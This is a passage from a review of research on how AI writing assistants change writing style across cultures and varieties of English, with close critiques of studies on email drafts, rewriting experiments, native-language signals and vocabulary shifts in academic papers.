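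Translation affects the comparison between countries more directly. The researchers checked their English translations of the Japanese emails by translating them back into Japanese, and a bilingual speaker reviewed them. But a score per 100 words depends on how many English words the translator uses. An email with 6 markers scores 7.5 if the translation has 80 words and 6 if it has 100. Japanese also often expresses politeness through verb endings and verb choice, which English can only suggest with extra phrases. Translation is less of a problem for measuring the drafts' effect within each country, because the same procedure applied to all three of a person's emails.

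One bilingual coder counted all the markers and consulted the Japanese originals while doing so, so the coder must have known which country each email came from. Automated checks caught phrases scored differently in different emails, but they can't show whether another reader would agree that a sentence is an understatement or a disguised refusal. Apologies and thanks are easier to recognise and account for much of the contrast between the drafts, so a second coder would probably have found the same main effect with somewhat different numbers.

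The small number of drafts may be a more serious limit. Each style had only three, one for each situation, and the researchers chose them to be as different as possible. That is a sensible way to test whether style can carry over at all, but it means the shifts of 3.70 and 4.90 are close to the most these models would produce in such situations. An ordinary user would usually see a less extreme draft.

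### What the models wrote before anyone edited it

The 54 candidate drafts are better evidence of what ordinary users see. Each model's figure for a single prompt language is an average of nine drafts, in markers per 100 words:

| Language of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 11.89 | 11.47 | 8.08 | 10.48 |
| English | 8.65 | 8.02 | 6.57 | 7.75 |
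| Both together | 10.27 | 9.74 | 7.33 | |

All three models wrote in a more high-context style when the prompt was in Japanese, so none of them had a single style for every user. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. Claude's drafts from English prompts scored as more high-context on average than GPT-5.5's drafts from Japanese prompts. With so few drafts in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance, and the study doesn't test whether they are.

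These scores make it doubtful that such assistants pull everyone toward American directness. The low-context drafts in the experiment had the fewest markers of the six available for each situation, yet they left American emails only about half a marker below their usual level. A more typical draft would have more markers, so it would probably make Americans more deferential than when they write alone. For the Japanese, even the drafts with the most markers barely raised the score, and a more typical draft would probably lower it. If the effect is proportional, a draft halfway between the two extremes would raise the American score by about 2.2 markers and lower the Japanese score by about 1.7. Both groups would then move toward a style between the two rather than a Western one.

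Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Email in the Era of LLMs*, found a similar tendency with a different measure. In their game, players act as a human resources officer at a fictional company and write emails to handle situations such as refusing a new employee a private office. A language model rated the tone of emails by people and by other models. The models mostly wrote formal, empathetic emails, while the human emails varied much more, and some were neither formal nor empathetic. People often express empathy in office emails by thanking the reader or acknowledging the reader's difficulties, which Sakai and colleagues would count as high-context. Some of what their score records as a Japanese style could therefore be the models' usual politeness.

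Prompt language also creates a problem for people who work in more than one language. A Japanese employee who prompts in English will tend to get a more direct email than one who prompts in Japanese, even if both are writing to the same boss. Anyone trying to infer an assistant's default from its users' emails would need to know which language the users prompted in.

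## What happens when a model rewrites a finished text

In the email experiment, people decided how much of each draft to keep, so the results mix the models' style with the users' choices. Rewriting studies leave the user out. Researchers take a text that someone wrote without AI, tell a model to improve or rephrase it, and compare the two versions. The writer's topic, background and command of English are the same for both, so any systematic difference comes from the model and its instructions. But because no user can reject or undo the model's changes, the results show what a model offers its users, which may differ from what they end up sending.

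Most rewriting studies measure a loss of variety or of recognisable features, which is not evidence of Westernisation by itself.

### The range of styles

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study. It covers more than 880,000 texts from seven collections, but it uses most of them to compare writing before and after ChatGPT, and no model rewrote those. The main rewriting test used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release.

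Three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrote each text. One prompt asked the model only to rephrase the text, and another asked for "the best syntax and grammar". The researchers also tried ten other prompts with GPT-3.5, including requests for clarity, conciseness and formality.

They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures:

- the type-token ratio
- the number of words that occur only once
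- the Shannon entropy of the vocabulary, which is higher when a text spreads its uses over many different words
- the Simpson index, the chance that two words drawn at random are the same
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If three texts score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and their rewrites score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the mean stays the same but the variance falls by 75%.

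| Model and prompt | Change in variance, abstracts | Change in variance, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's abstract reports that variance fell by 21–50%. That range omits a significant fall of 18% and the one increase, which was not significant on the main test (p = 0.066). Variance still fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Because variance is based on squared distances, a fall of 21–50% corresponds to a fall of about 11–29% in standard deviation.

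The results for other collections were less consistent. When Gemini was given the rephrasing prompt, variance fell by 58% in congressional speeches but did not change significantly in short reactions to news articles.

Text length could explain part of the fall, because it affects both the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur only once. If a model shortens long stories more than short ones, the rewrites will be closer in length, and their scores may converge even if their styles do not. The description of the score includes no correction for length. Comparing equal-length samples from each version would be a simple check.

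The study's models were also old by the time the journal published it. But *Voice Under Revision*, which used GPT-5.4 and recent Gemini and Claude models, found that its 13 style markers moved in the same direction for every model. The largest changes were in vocabulary and function words, such as "the" and "of", and the average number of commas per text rose from about 8 to 13. However, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per text, while Claude split them, adding nine.

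Sourati and colleagues did not compare cultures. Several of their text collections come from Americans, including members of Congress, students at two Texas universities and US-based crowd workers. When a model narrows the range of styles among these writers, it cannot be Westernising them, because they are already Western.

### Guessing who wrote the original

A rewrite can also hide clues about the original author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts to predict author traits known from questionnaires or public records, then ran the same classifiers on the rewrites. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The last column shows the share of the classifier's advantage over chance that disappeared on the rewrites.

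| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The reported average fall is 6%, meaning about 6 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large part of what the classifiers could detect, because they were not very good to begin with. After the rewrite, they could detect almost nothing about age.

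Some of the loss may come from the test itself. A classifier trained only on human originals may do badly on rewrites because its training data included none. Training another classifier on the rewrites would show how much information about the author they still contain.

The researchers also found that rewriting weakened only some of the individual clues. Women used more negative emotion words than men in the originals (d = 0.25), but the difference was much smaller in the rewrites (d = 0.09). The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, from 0.190 before rewriting to 0.199 after. Some links that the paper counts as lost also changed little but were no longer statistically significant. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends went from 0.075 to 0.060, and the one between extraversion and pronouns from 0.064 to 0.055. The paper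 prints the same p-value and confidence interval for these two weakened links, despite their different sample sizes, so at least one entry is probably a mistake.

After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers' errors skewed toward labelling the texts' authors as older, male, Democratic, morally concerned, open and agreeable. The classifiers less often labelled authors as extraverted, or as high in empathy except for personal distress. The largest effects were for party (d = 1.35) and age (d = 1.09).

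These effect sizes compare repeated training runs rather than people. The empathy test has almost 6,700 degrees of freedom, but the texts came from 57 authors. As with the modification rates in the autocomplete study, adding runs makes a result look more certain but adds no information about writers.

The labels for age, gender and party also need care because they came only from the speeches of 710 members of Congress, in a record that runs from the 1870s to 2017. *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Newcomb, 2026) repeats the researchers' description of the rewrites as sounding "politically liberal", but what it meant to be a Democrat changed over that period. A formal rewrite of a speech might resemble older members' speeches for reasons unrelated to age or politics. A classifier that can only choose between Democrat and Republican could not detect a move toward Finnish or Indian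 norms.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues used the three largest collections to test whether writing in general became more uniform once chatbots were available. They calculated the monthly variance in complexity for 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The series run from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news series, which ends a year earlier.

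The statistical model separates an immediate jump at ChatGPT's launch from a change in the trend afterwards:

| Collection | Monthly trend before launch | Jump at launch | Monthly trend after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0022 |
| Local news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0023 |

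In all three collections, the trend turned downward or fell more steeply after ChatGPT's launch, although the evidence for news is borderline (p = 0.049). Only news had a significant immediate drop. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before the launch.

The press summary in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats the paper's claim that the launch coincided with "a sharp drop in variability", without saying that the drop occurred in only one of three collections. It also wrongly says that AI use continued to reduce the complexity of language, when the average complexity measures rose and the differences between texts shrank.

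To connect the trends to AI, the researchers used Binoculars, a program that flags a text as machine-written when a language model finds its wording unusually predictable. They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether the share of flagged texts in past months helps predict the variance beyond what past variance predicts. The share helped for abstracts (p = 0.036) and Reddit stories (p = 0.002), but not for news (p = 0.114). News is therefore the only collection with an immediate drop and the only one with no detectable link to AI use. Few local contributors could have adopted ChatGPT within weeks, so something else, such as a change in who wrote for Patch, may have caused the drop.

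The Reddit result is also fragile. The test used 20 months of history for both series, and its degrees of freedom imply that it estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. Only 24 of those months came after the launch. Many of the texts flagged before the launch were presumably false alarms.

Even a solid Granger result would show only that one series helps forecast another. Other changes after 2022 could have made texts more alike. The abstracts come from computational linguistics and computer vision, where a surge of papers on language models could have given many authors the same vocabulary. The series is consistent with the rewriting experiment, which supports the idea that AI contributed. But it doesn't identify the writers' cultures, so it can't show whose norms, if anyone's, the texts approached.

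### Changes in meaning and stance

Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting preserves meaning. In 87% of comparisons, the original and the rewrite had an embedding similarity above 0.95, and four of the researchers rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts an average of 2.97 out of 3. In March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from an experiment with users and a separate analysis of edits made by models alone.

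In the user experiment, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. They then split the second group into 28 light users, who used the model to generate less than 40% of their text, if any, and 27 heavy users. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people writing without AI to take no side. For example, if 30 of 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of 100 essays by heavy users would be.

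Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group, who wrote alone. They did not report finding writing easier. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's.

The experiment randomised access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The fair comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users' essays were neutral as often as the control group's, the increase for everyone with access would be about 34%, half the published figure. In addition, GPT-4o classified the essays' stances, and it may have misclassified hedged model prose as neutral.

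The model-only analysis avoids the problem of self-selection. It started with 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, which the students had revised in response to expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Because any revision changes a text, the students' revisions provide a baseline for how much change to expect without AI.

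The students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The researchers also measured how much each revision's word frequencies differed from the draft's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that distorted meaning the least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

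Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion. Gemini, asked to expand another essay, removed a joke about *Back to the Future*.

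The researchers say that edits often favoured self-driving cars, but they support this mainly with examples and don't report how many essays changed sides. The models had received expert comments on content even when they were told to fix only grammar, so they may have changed some of the substance to follow those comments. But the comments don't fully explain the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays changed even more when the models worked without them.

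Both studies could be right about meaning. Embedding similarity depends heavily on topic, so a score above 0.95 is much better evidence that the topic stayed the same than that the writer's position did. The studies also used different models and different kinds of writing.

With heavy AI use, the essays on money became more neutral, while the edited essays on cars seemed to become more favourable. A preference for balance alone would not explain both shifts in opinion.

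Abdulhai and colleagues also examined 18,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, choosing about 9,000 papers that each had one review written by a person and one that a detection program classified as machine-written. Scores in the machine-written reviews were about a point higher on average, and those reviews focused less on clarity and significance. Because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, but reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot may be less critical anyway. The reviews are examples of AI text in real use, but they don't show how a model changes a text that a person has finished.

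The researchers recruited only native English speakers living in the United States, to keep country and language from confounding the results, so these findings don't show a move toward a particular culture. They show that Americans can also lose their voice and even their position when a model rewrites their text, which makes it risky to call the same loss Westernisation when it happens to an Indian writer.

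### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Experiments on varieties of English address the cultural question more directly. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. They labelled 601 of the texts as Indian English, 261 as Singaporean, 89 as Nigerian and 539 as American. A program then searched the originals and the rewrites for 108 expressions and constructions typical of the three non-American varieties.

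When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 71.5% of the markers of politeness and social relations. "Respected sir" became "Hello", and "Kindly" became "Please". The models also removed 56.3% of the grammatical markers, such as the "about" in "discuss about", and 37.1% of the vocabulary, such as "do the needful", which became "take necessary action". They may have kept more of the vocabulary because it carries content that a rewrite has to preserve, while a sentence still makes sense without its marker of respect.

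The models removed 53% of the markers, but the paper's abstract gives an erasure rate of about 10%. The researchers seem to have reached the lower figure by counting texts without markers as having lost nothing. It is meant to average only texts with at least one marker, but the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests match all 1,490 texts, including the American ones. The 53% figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to an expression such as "kindly".

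The effect on a particular community's English is less clear. Many texts came from American email archives, including those of the energy company Enron, and the paper does not explain how the researchers established where each writer was from. If they relied on the markers, an American who wrote "kindly" could count as a speaker of Indian English. No speakers of these varieties judged whether the changes mattered to them. The tables also combine the three varieties, so there is no separate result for the 89 Nigerian texts.

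The models varied widely on the paper's erasure measure, with Mistral-7B scoring 20.5% and Qwen3-8B 3.5%. But Qwen's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, so it may have been doing the task differently rather than preserving the text better.

Navneet and colleagues interpret the replacements as favouring Western directness. "Hello" is certainly less deferential than "Respected sir", and this substitution is better evidence of the direction of change than a fall in variance, because it shows what replaced the original. But "please" and "discuss" are also standard in Britain, Australia and much Indian writing. The list contains no American expressions, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also have removed "touch base" or "y'all". If so, they would be removing whatever sounds regional or informal, including American expressions.

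### First languages under the surface

Even without recognisable regional expressions, a person's English can contain traces from which a classifier can guess their first language. These traces are called a native-language signal. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested how much editing this signal survives. They used 450 learner essays, 50 from speakers of each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. Before asking GPT-4o to guess each writer's first language, they masked names, places and non-English words so that the model could not rely on clues such as a mention of Delhi.

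GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's native language for 88.9% of the original essays. After human experts had corrected only the errors, it still got 85.1% right, so grammar mistakes were not the main clue. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar without limits on its edits, and to 28.7% when it paraphrased the essays with instructions to preserve their meaning and tone. Guessing among the nine languages would be right about 11% of the time.

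In one essay, a Hindi speaker often began sentences with "As we know", which the researchers connect with Indian English and South Asian teaching, and wrote of learning English "to live well in this world". Both features remained after the grammar correction. The paraphrase used "As we know" less often and replaced literal phrases with idiomatic ones, and GPT-4o then misidentified the writer as a Chinese speaker.

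The loss also affected Western writers. After paraphrasing, GPT-4o still identified 46% of the Hindi speakers, 48% of the Spanish speakers and 40% of the Chinese speakers. Given the overall accuracy, the average for the other six languages, which include French, German and Italian, must have been about 21%. One would expect the opposite pattern if paraphrasing mainly affected non-Western writers, although guessing habits affect these figures.

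Inferring the direction of a change from a classifier's mistakes can be misleading, because the mistakes may reflect the classifier's default guess. When unsure, GPT-4o tended to guess Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus tended to guess Chinese. That difference came from the classifiers, not the paraphrases. A similar bias could explain the "older" and "Democratic" labels in the study of personal traits. Uluslu and colleagues also gave the classifier no option for native American English, only "Other", so their test could not have detected Americanisation.

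A direct test would take little work because the India–United States autocomplete study already includes essays by 24 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote without suggestions. Researchers could have a model rewrite all of them and measure whether the rewritten Indian essays are closer than the originals to the unaided American essays. They would also need to check whether the American essays moved just as far from their originals, toward a machine style.

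### A variety from inside the United States

African American English further complicates the label "Western", because its speakers are American. It has its own grammatical rules, including the habitual "be", so "he be working" means that he usually works. An assistant that replaces this with standard American English moves the writer's prose toward the norm of other Americans.

There seem to be no counts, like those for Indian English, of which features rewriting removes from African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes related work in its background section, including a 2023 study by Deas and colleagues in which models converted texts between African American and mainstream American English. The models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the African American input. The paper also cites Wu and colleagues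 (2025), who found that African American users felt alienated by AI writing tools both when the tools failed to recognise their English and when they tried to imitate it.

Models can also fail to imitate other varieties of English. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of world Englishes, one contributor describes asking a chatbot to put a paragraph into Nigerian English and getting Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language that a Nigerian academic would be unlikely to use in a journal article. Another contributor argues that standard American English is the only dominant variety left in models' formal writing. This is an expert's impression that the rewriting experiments have not yet tested.

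## Changes in published writing since language models arrived

Authors and editors can reject a model's changes before a paper is published, so published papers give a better idea of ordinary use than the rewriting experiments do. But nobody controlled who used an assistant. The same years also brought better machine translation, new research topics and many new authors, any of which could have changed the average paper. Papers do list names and affiliations, which researchers can use to guess an author's first language.

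### How many papers show signs of assistance

Most estimates rely on words that suddenly became more common after 2022. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched 1,194,287 open-access papers for 379 such words. For a given word, they fitted a straight line to the share of papers that used it each year from 2018 to 2022, then extended the line to estimate how many later papers would have used the word if language models didn't exist.

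For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points is a lower bound on the share of abstracts written with assistance. The group's earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used gaps of this kind. But a third of the abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so the extra 17 points must come from the other 67%. That raises the bound to 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%:

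assisted share ≥ (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The two sides are equal only if every assisted text contains the word. The researchers therefore counted papers that used at least one word from a larger set, chosen so that nearly all recent papers had one. In simulations with a known answer, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

On this measure, 77% of the papers from 2025 showed signs of assistance, as did 89% of those from December. For abstracts alone, the figures were 53% and 68%. For 2024, earlier studies that used the simple gap estimated a share of 12% to 16%, while the new method gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers.

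The 89% includes any paper with signs of assistance somewhere in its main text, however little the assistant changed. For random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. The result also depends on extending a line three years beyond the data. The estimate is too high if scientists have picked up the marker words from reading, and too low if they delete words that look machine-written. Surveys offer some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for writing help.

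Estimates for other fields are older. A chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1,121,912 papers up to September 2024, and reports that signs of assistance grew fastest in computer science and were much weaker in mathematics. The estimates depend heavily on the method. Two groups prompted models to produce sample text, then looked for similar wording in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. Their estimates were 35% and 18%.

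### Do non-native writers use assistance more?

Researchers outside the mainly English-speaking countries very probably use AI writing assistance more than researchers in them. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from outside those countries show signs of assistance, compared with 37% from within them. The estimates are 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for Britain. All these figures assign papers to countries by the first author's affiliation.

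The method may exaggerate this gap, because English-speaking authors already used more of the marker words before 2023. Suppose 85% of papers in both groups now contain a marker word, but without AI assistance 76% of the English-speaking group's papers and 46% of the others' would have. The formula assumes that every assisted paper contains a marker word, and gives assisted shares of about 38% and 72%. If only 90% of assisted papers contain one, the true shares are about 64% and 89%. The gap shrinks from about 35 points to about 25, because the formula underestimates the assisted share most where marker words were already common.

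Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT and trained 48 classifiers to recognise the revisions. By the end of 2023, the share of abstracts the classifiers flagged had reached about 22% in computer science and 3.5% in mathematics. Non-native speakers and junior researchers were significantly more likely to have used the model.

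Cong and Zhu also found that authors who adopted ChatGPT moved toward its style, while other authors changed less, and that this shift was stronger among non-native adopters. The comparison of adopters with other authors is partly circular because the classifiers identify adopters by their ChatGPT-like style. An author whose prose drifted that way for another reason would also count as an adopter.

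The use of marker words has also converged between countries. Before 2023, these words were much rarer in papers from countries where English is not the main language than in papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they were about equally common in both. English-speaking authors also used them more than their earlier trend predicted, so both groups had moved toward the models' vocabulary. Authors in other countries changed more, which closed the gap, but they were not converging on the way English-speaking scientists wrote in 2022.

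### Can a classifier still identify an author's first language?

Marker words were chosen because models overuse them, so they can't show what happened to the rest of an author's style. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, asked whether traces of authors' native languages in academic English have faded. Papers don't list their authors' first languages, so the researchers inferred them. They used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the two most likely countries of origin from each author's name. They labeled an author with a country only if it was one of those two and also the location of the author's institution. They kept papers with at most five authors where the first, second and last had the same label, and treated that country's main official language as the authors' first language.

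This produced fairly reliable labels, which the researchers checked by hand, but the sample was unusual because it left out most emigrants and mixed international teams, as well as Americans whose names the model associates with other countries. The eight groups were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with no Indian group.

Utami and Sasano fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, dated 1999 to 2021. They then tested the models on 1,200 computational linguistics papers, 50 for each group in each of three periods. The first period ends in 2015, before Google introduced neural machine translation, and the last begins in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Where they found fewer than 50 papers, they used some twice. The models read only each paper's title and abstract. Random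 guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

The last Gemma 3 figure may be too low. The study's results for the eight groups average 61.5%, and with groups of equal size that average should equal the overall accuracy.

The fall between the first two periods was statistically significant for both classifiers (p = 0.02 and p = 0.008), but the fall after 2022 was not (p = 0.66 and p = 0.31). Researchers who compared only the first and last periods could easily have attributed the drop of 9 to 13 points to language models, although most of it happened before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

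Utami and Sasano suspect machine translation, but they have no data on who used it. Accuracy would also have fallen if fewer authors wrote about their own language after 2015, even if their English had stayed the same. Computational linguists often work on their own language, so a reader could guess that Japanese speakers wrote a 2010 paper about splitting Japanese sentences into words. Uluslu and colleagues masked clues like these in their learner essays, but Utami and Sasano describe no such step.

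The results don't rule out an effect from the assistants either. With 400 papers per period, the difference between two accuracy figures has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the study could reliably detect only a fall of nine or ten points. The timing of the larger fall is also uncertain, because the earlier fall exceeded the later one by only about one standard error for either classifier.

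### Which languages became harder to identify

The overall figures hide large differences between groups. The table gives F1 scores:

| Group | Qwen3, to 2015 | 2016–22 | 2023–25 | Gemma 3, to 2015 | 2016–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.648 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.679 | 0.522 | 0.576 |
| British | 0.602 | 0.438 | 0.406 | 0.565 | 0.435 | 0.235 |
| French | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.723 |
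| German | 0.686 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.694 | 0.559 | 0.581 |
| Italian | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.703 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.688 |
| Chinese | 0.876 | 0.815 | 0.869 | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.885 |
| Japanese | 0.758 | 0.553 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.615 | 0.508 |
| Korean | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.651 | 0.590 |

British English became much harder to recognise. Qwen3 identified 28 of the 50 British papers from the first period but 14 from the last, and Gemma 3's count fell from 26 to 8. Gemma 3 misclassified most of the others as American. Utami and Sasano connect this with the dominance of American English in the models' training text.

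The study also concludes that the Japanese and Korean signals weakened, perhaps because assistants correct habits carried over from those languages' word order. This fits the Japanese results, where Qwen3 recognised 36 of 50 papers at first and only 15 later. But Qwen3 became better at recognising Korean papers, identifying 38 in the first period and 49 in the last. Its F1 score fell because it also began to label other authors' papers as Korean. In the last period it gave that label to 106 papers, 57 of them wrongly. Gemma 3 also labelled 106 papers Korean, 60 of them wrongly.

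These mistakes weaken the argument about American English. In the last period, Qwen3 wrongly labelled 45 papers American, fewer than it wrongly labelled Korean. Academic English is unlikely to be becoming more Korean, so the classifiers probably fall back on certain labels when unsure, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Uluslu and colleagues. The confusion of British with American papers may still reflect a real change. Counting spellings such as "colour" and "color" in the British papers would be an easy way to check.

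Chinese and French did not follow the general decline. Utami and Sasano speculate that domestic models such as Qwen and DeepSeek affect Chinese authors' English differently, but two other findings count against this. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave very similar answers in English, and the grammar profile of Qwen's text mostly resembled those of other models. Low use of assistants doesn't seem to be the reason either, if Chinese computational linguists resemble Chinese biomedical researchers, who are among the heaviest users. Chinese authors may have kept writing about recognisably Chinese subjects. For French, the results fell slightly with one classifier and rose with the other.

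### Rewriting the same abstracts

To isolate the effect of a model, Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 rewrite the titles and abstracts of the test papers from all three periods. They used one prompt for proofreading, one for correcting grammar, spelling and phrasing, and one for rewriting to the standard of a high-quality publication. They never used a model to classify text it had rewritten.

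The average F1 score fell in every combination, by 0.15 to 0.35. For the oldest abstracts, it fell from above 0.7 to between 0.37 and 0.57. The researchers averaged the results over the three prompts, so the scores don't show whether asking for proofreading lowered the score less than asking for a full rewrite.

Utami and Sasano describe these results as an upper bound on current practice, because a single model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors may use no assistant or use one for only a few sentences. The bound isn't strict, since an author can also have a model draft the whole abstract. When GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from 2016–2022, F1 fell by about 0.20 with both classifiers. It fell by less than 0.02 between that period and the next without any rewriting by the researchers. Utami and Sasano cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that assistance affected 22% of computer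 science papers by late 2024. If a model had rewritten the abstracts of those papers as thoroughly, one would expect F1 to fall by roughly 0.04, which is probably too small for a study of this size to detect.

The rewritten texts are no better as evidence of a move toward American English, because the apparent shift depends on which classifier labels them. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, Qwen3 labelled about 114 of the 400 American, up from 58. Gemma 3 labelled about 85 of the same rewrites American and 99 Korean.

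### Fewer articles, longer noun phrases

Counts of grammatical features avoid this problem because they measure changes in the text itself. Utami and Sasano tracked nine features, including the use of articles ("a", "an" and "the"). Up to 2015, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors, whose languages lack articles, used fewer of them than French, German and Italian authors. After 2022, the European authors' use fell sharply, toward the level once typical of East Asian authors. If assistants were moving everyone toward native English, the East Asian authors should have started using more articles instead.

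Utami and Sasano interpret this as movement toward a register typical of language models rather than toward native English. A likely mechanism is the dense, noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found in model prose, which can reduce the number of articles. For example, shortening "the accuracy of the classifier" to "classifier accuracy" removes two articles. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content, also rose in every group after 2022, as expected under this explanation.

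The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers report no significance tests for these features, and 50 abstracts is a small sample. They also say the nine features together moved closer to American English, which is hard to reconcile with their reading of the articles. The comparison is difficult partly because American authors use assistants too. Their papers from 2024 no longer show how native speakers write without AI, so other authors whose writing becomes more like theirs may only be moving toward the same AI style. The proper baseline is American writing from before 2023.

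### Forty-four years of conference papers

A much larger collection of papers shows the same compression of noun phrases. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. They trained a classifier to separate papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 using only 157 function words, which reveal little about a paper's subject. It scored 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.581 on papers from 2011–2016, split at 2014. The sharpest change was a fall in "of", along with "a" and "an", as phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" gave way to "user interface adaptation".

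Kosch and colleagues agree with Utami and Sasano that the change started before language models could have caused it. Average word length stayed close to 5.2 letters from 1982 to 2020, and the best-fitting break in its trend came in 2022. The break for the share of long words came in 2021, and authors had submitted their papers for that year's conference in September 2020. Authors could not have used ChatGPT widely for any conference before the one in 2024.

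But the two studies differ on when the change happened. Utami and Sasano place the main shift around 2016, when word length in CHI papers was still flat. If machine translation had changed academic English in general, CHI papers might also show some effect, unless few CHI authors relied on machine translation.

Papers at CHI also changed most after 2023, when authors had access to assistants. The Flesch reading ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, dropped from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023 and 18.6 in 2026, so about 70% of the fall came in the last three years. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up an existing trend. That is plausible, but CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and more than doubled in size by 2026. The study didn't follow the same authors over time, so it can't separate the effect of new tools from the effect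 of new authors. It also doesn't report results by first language.

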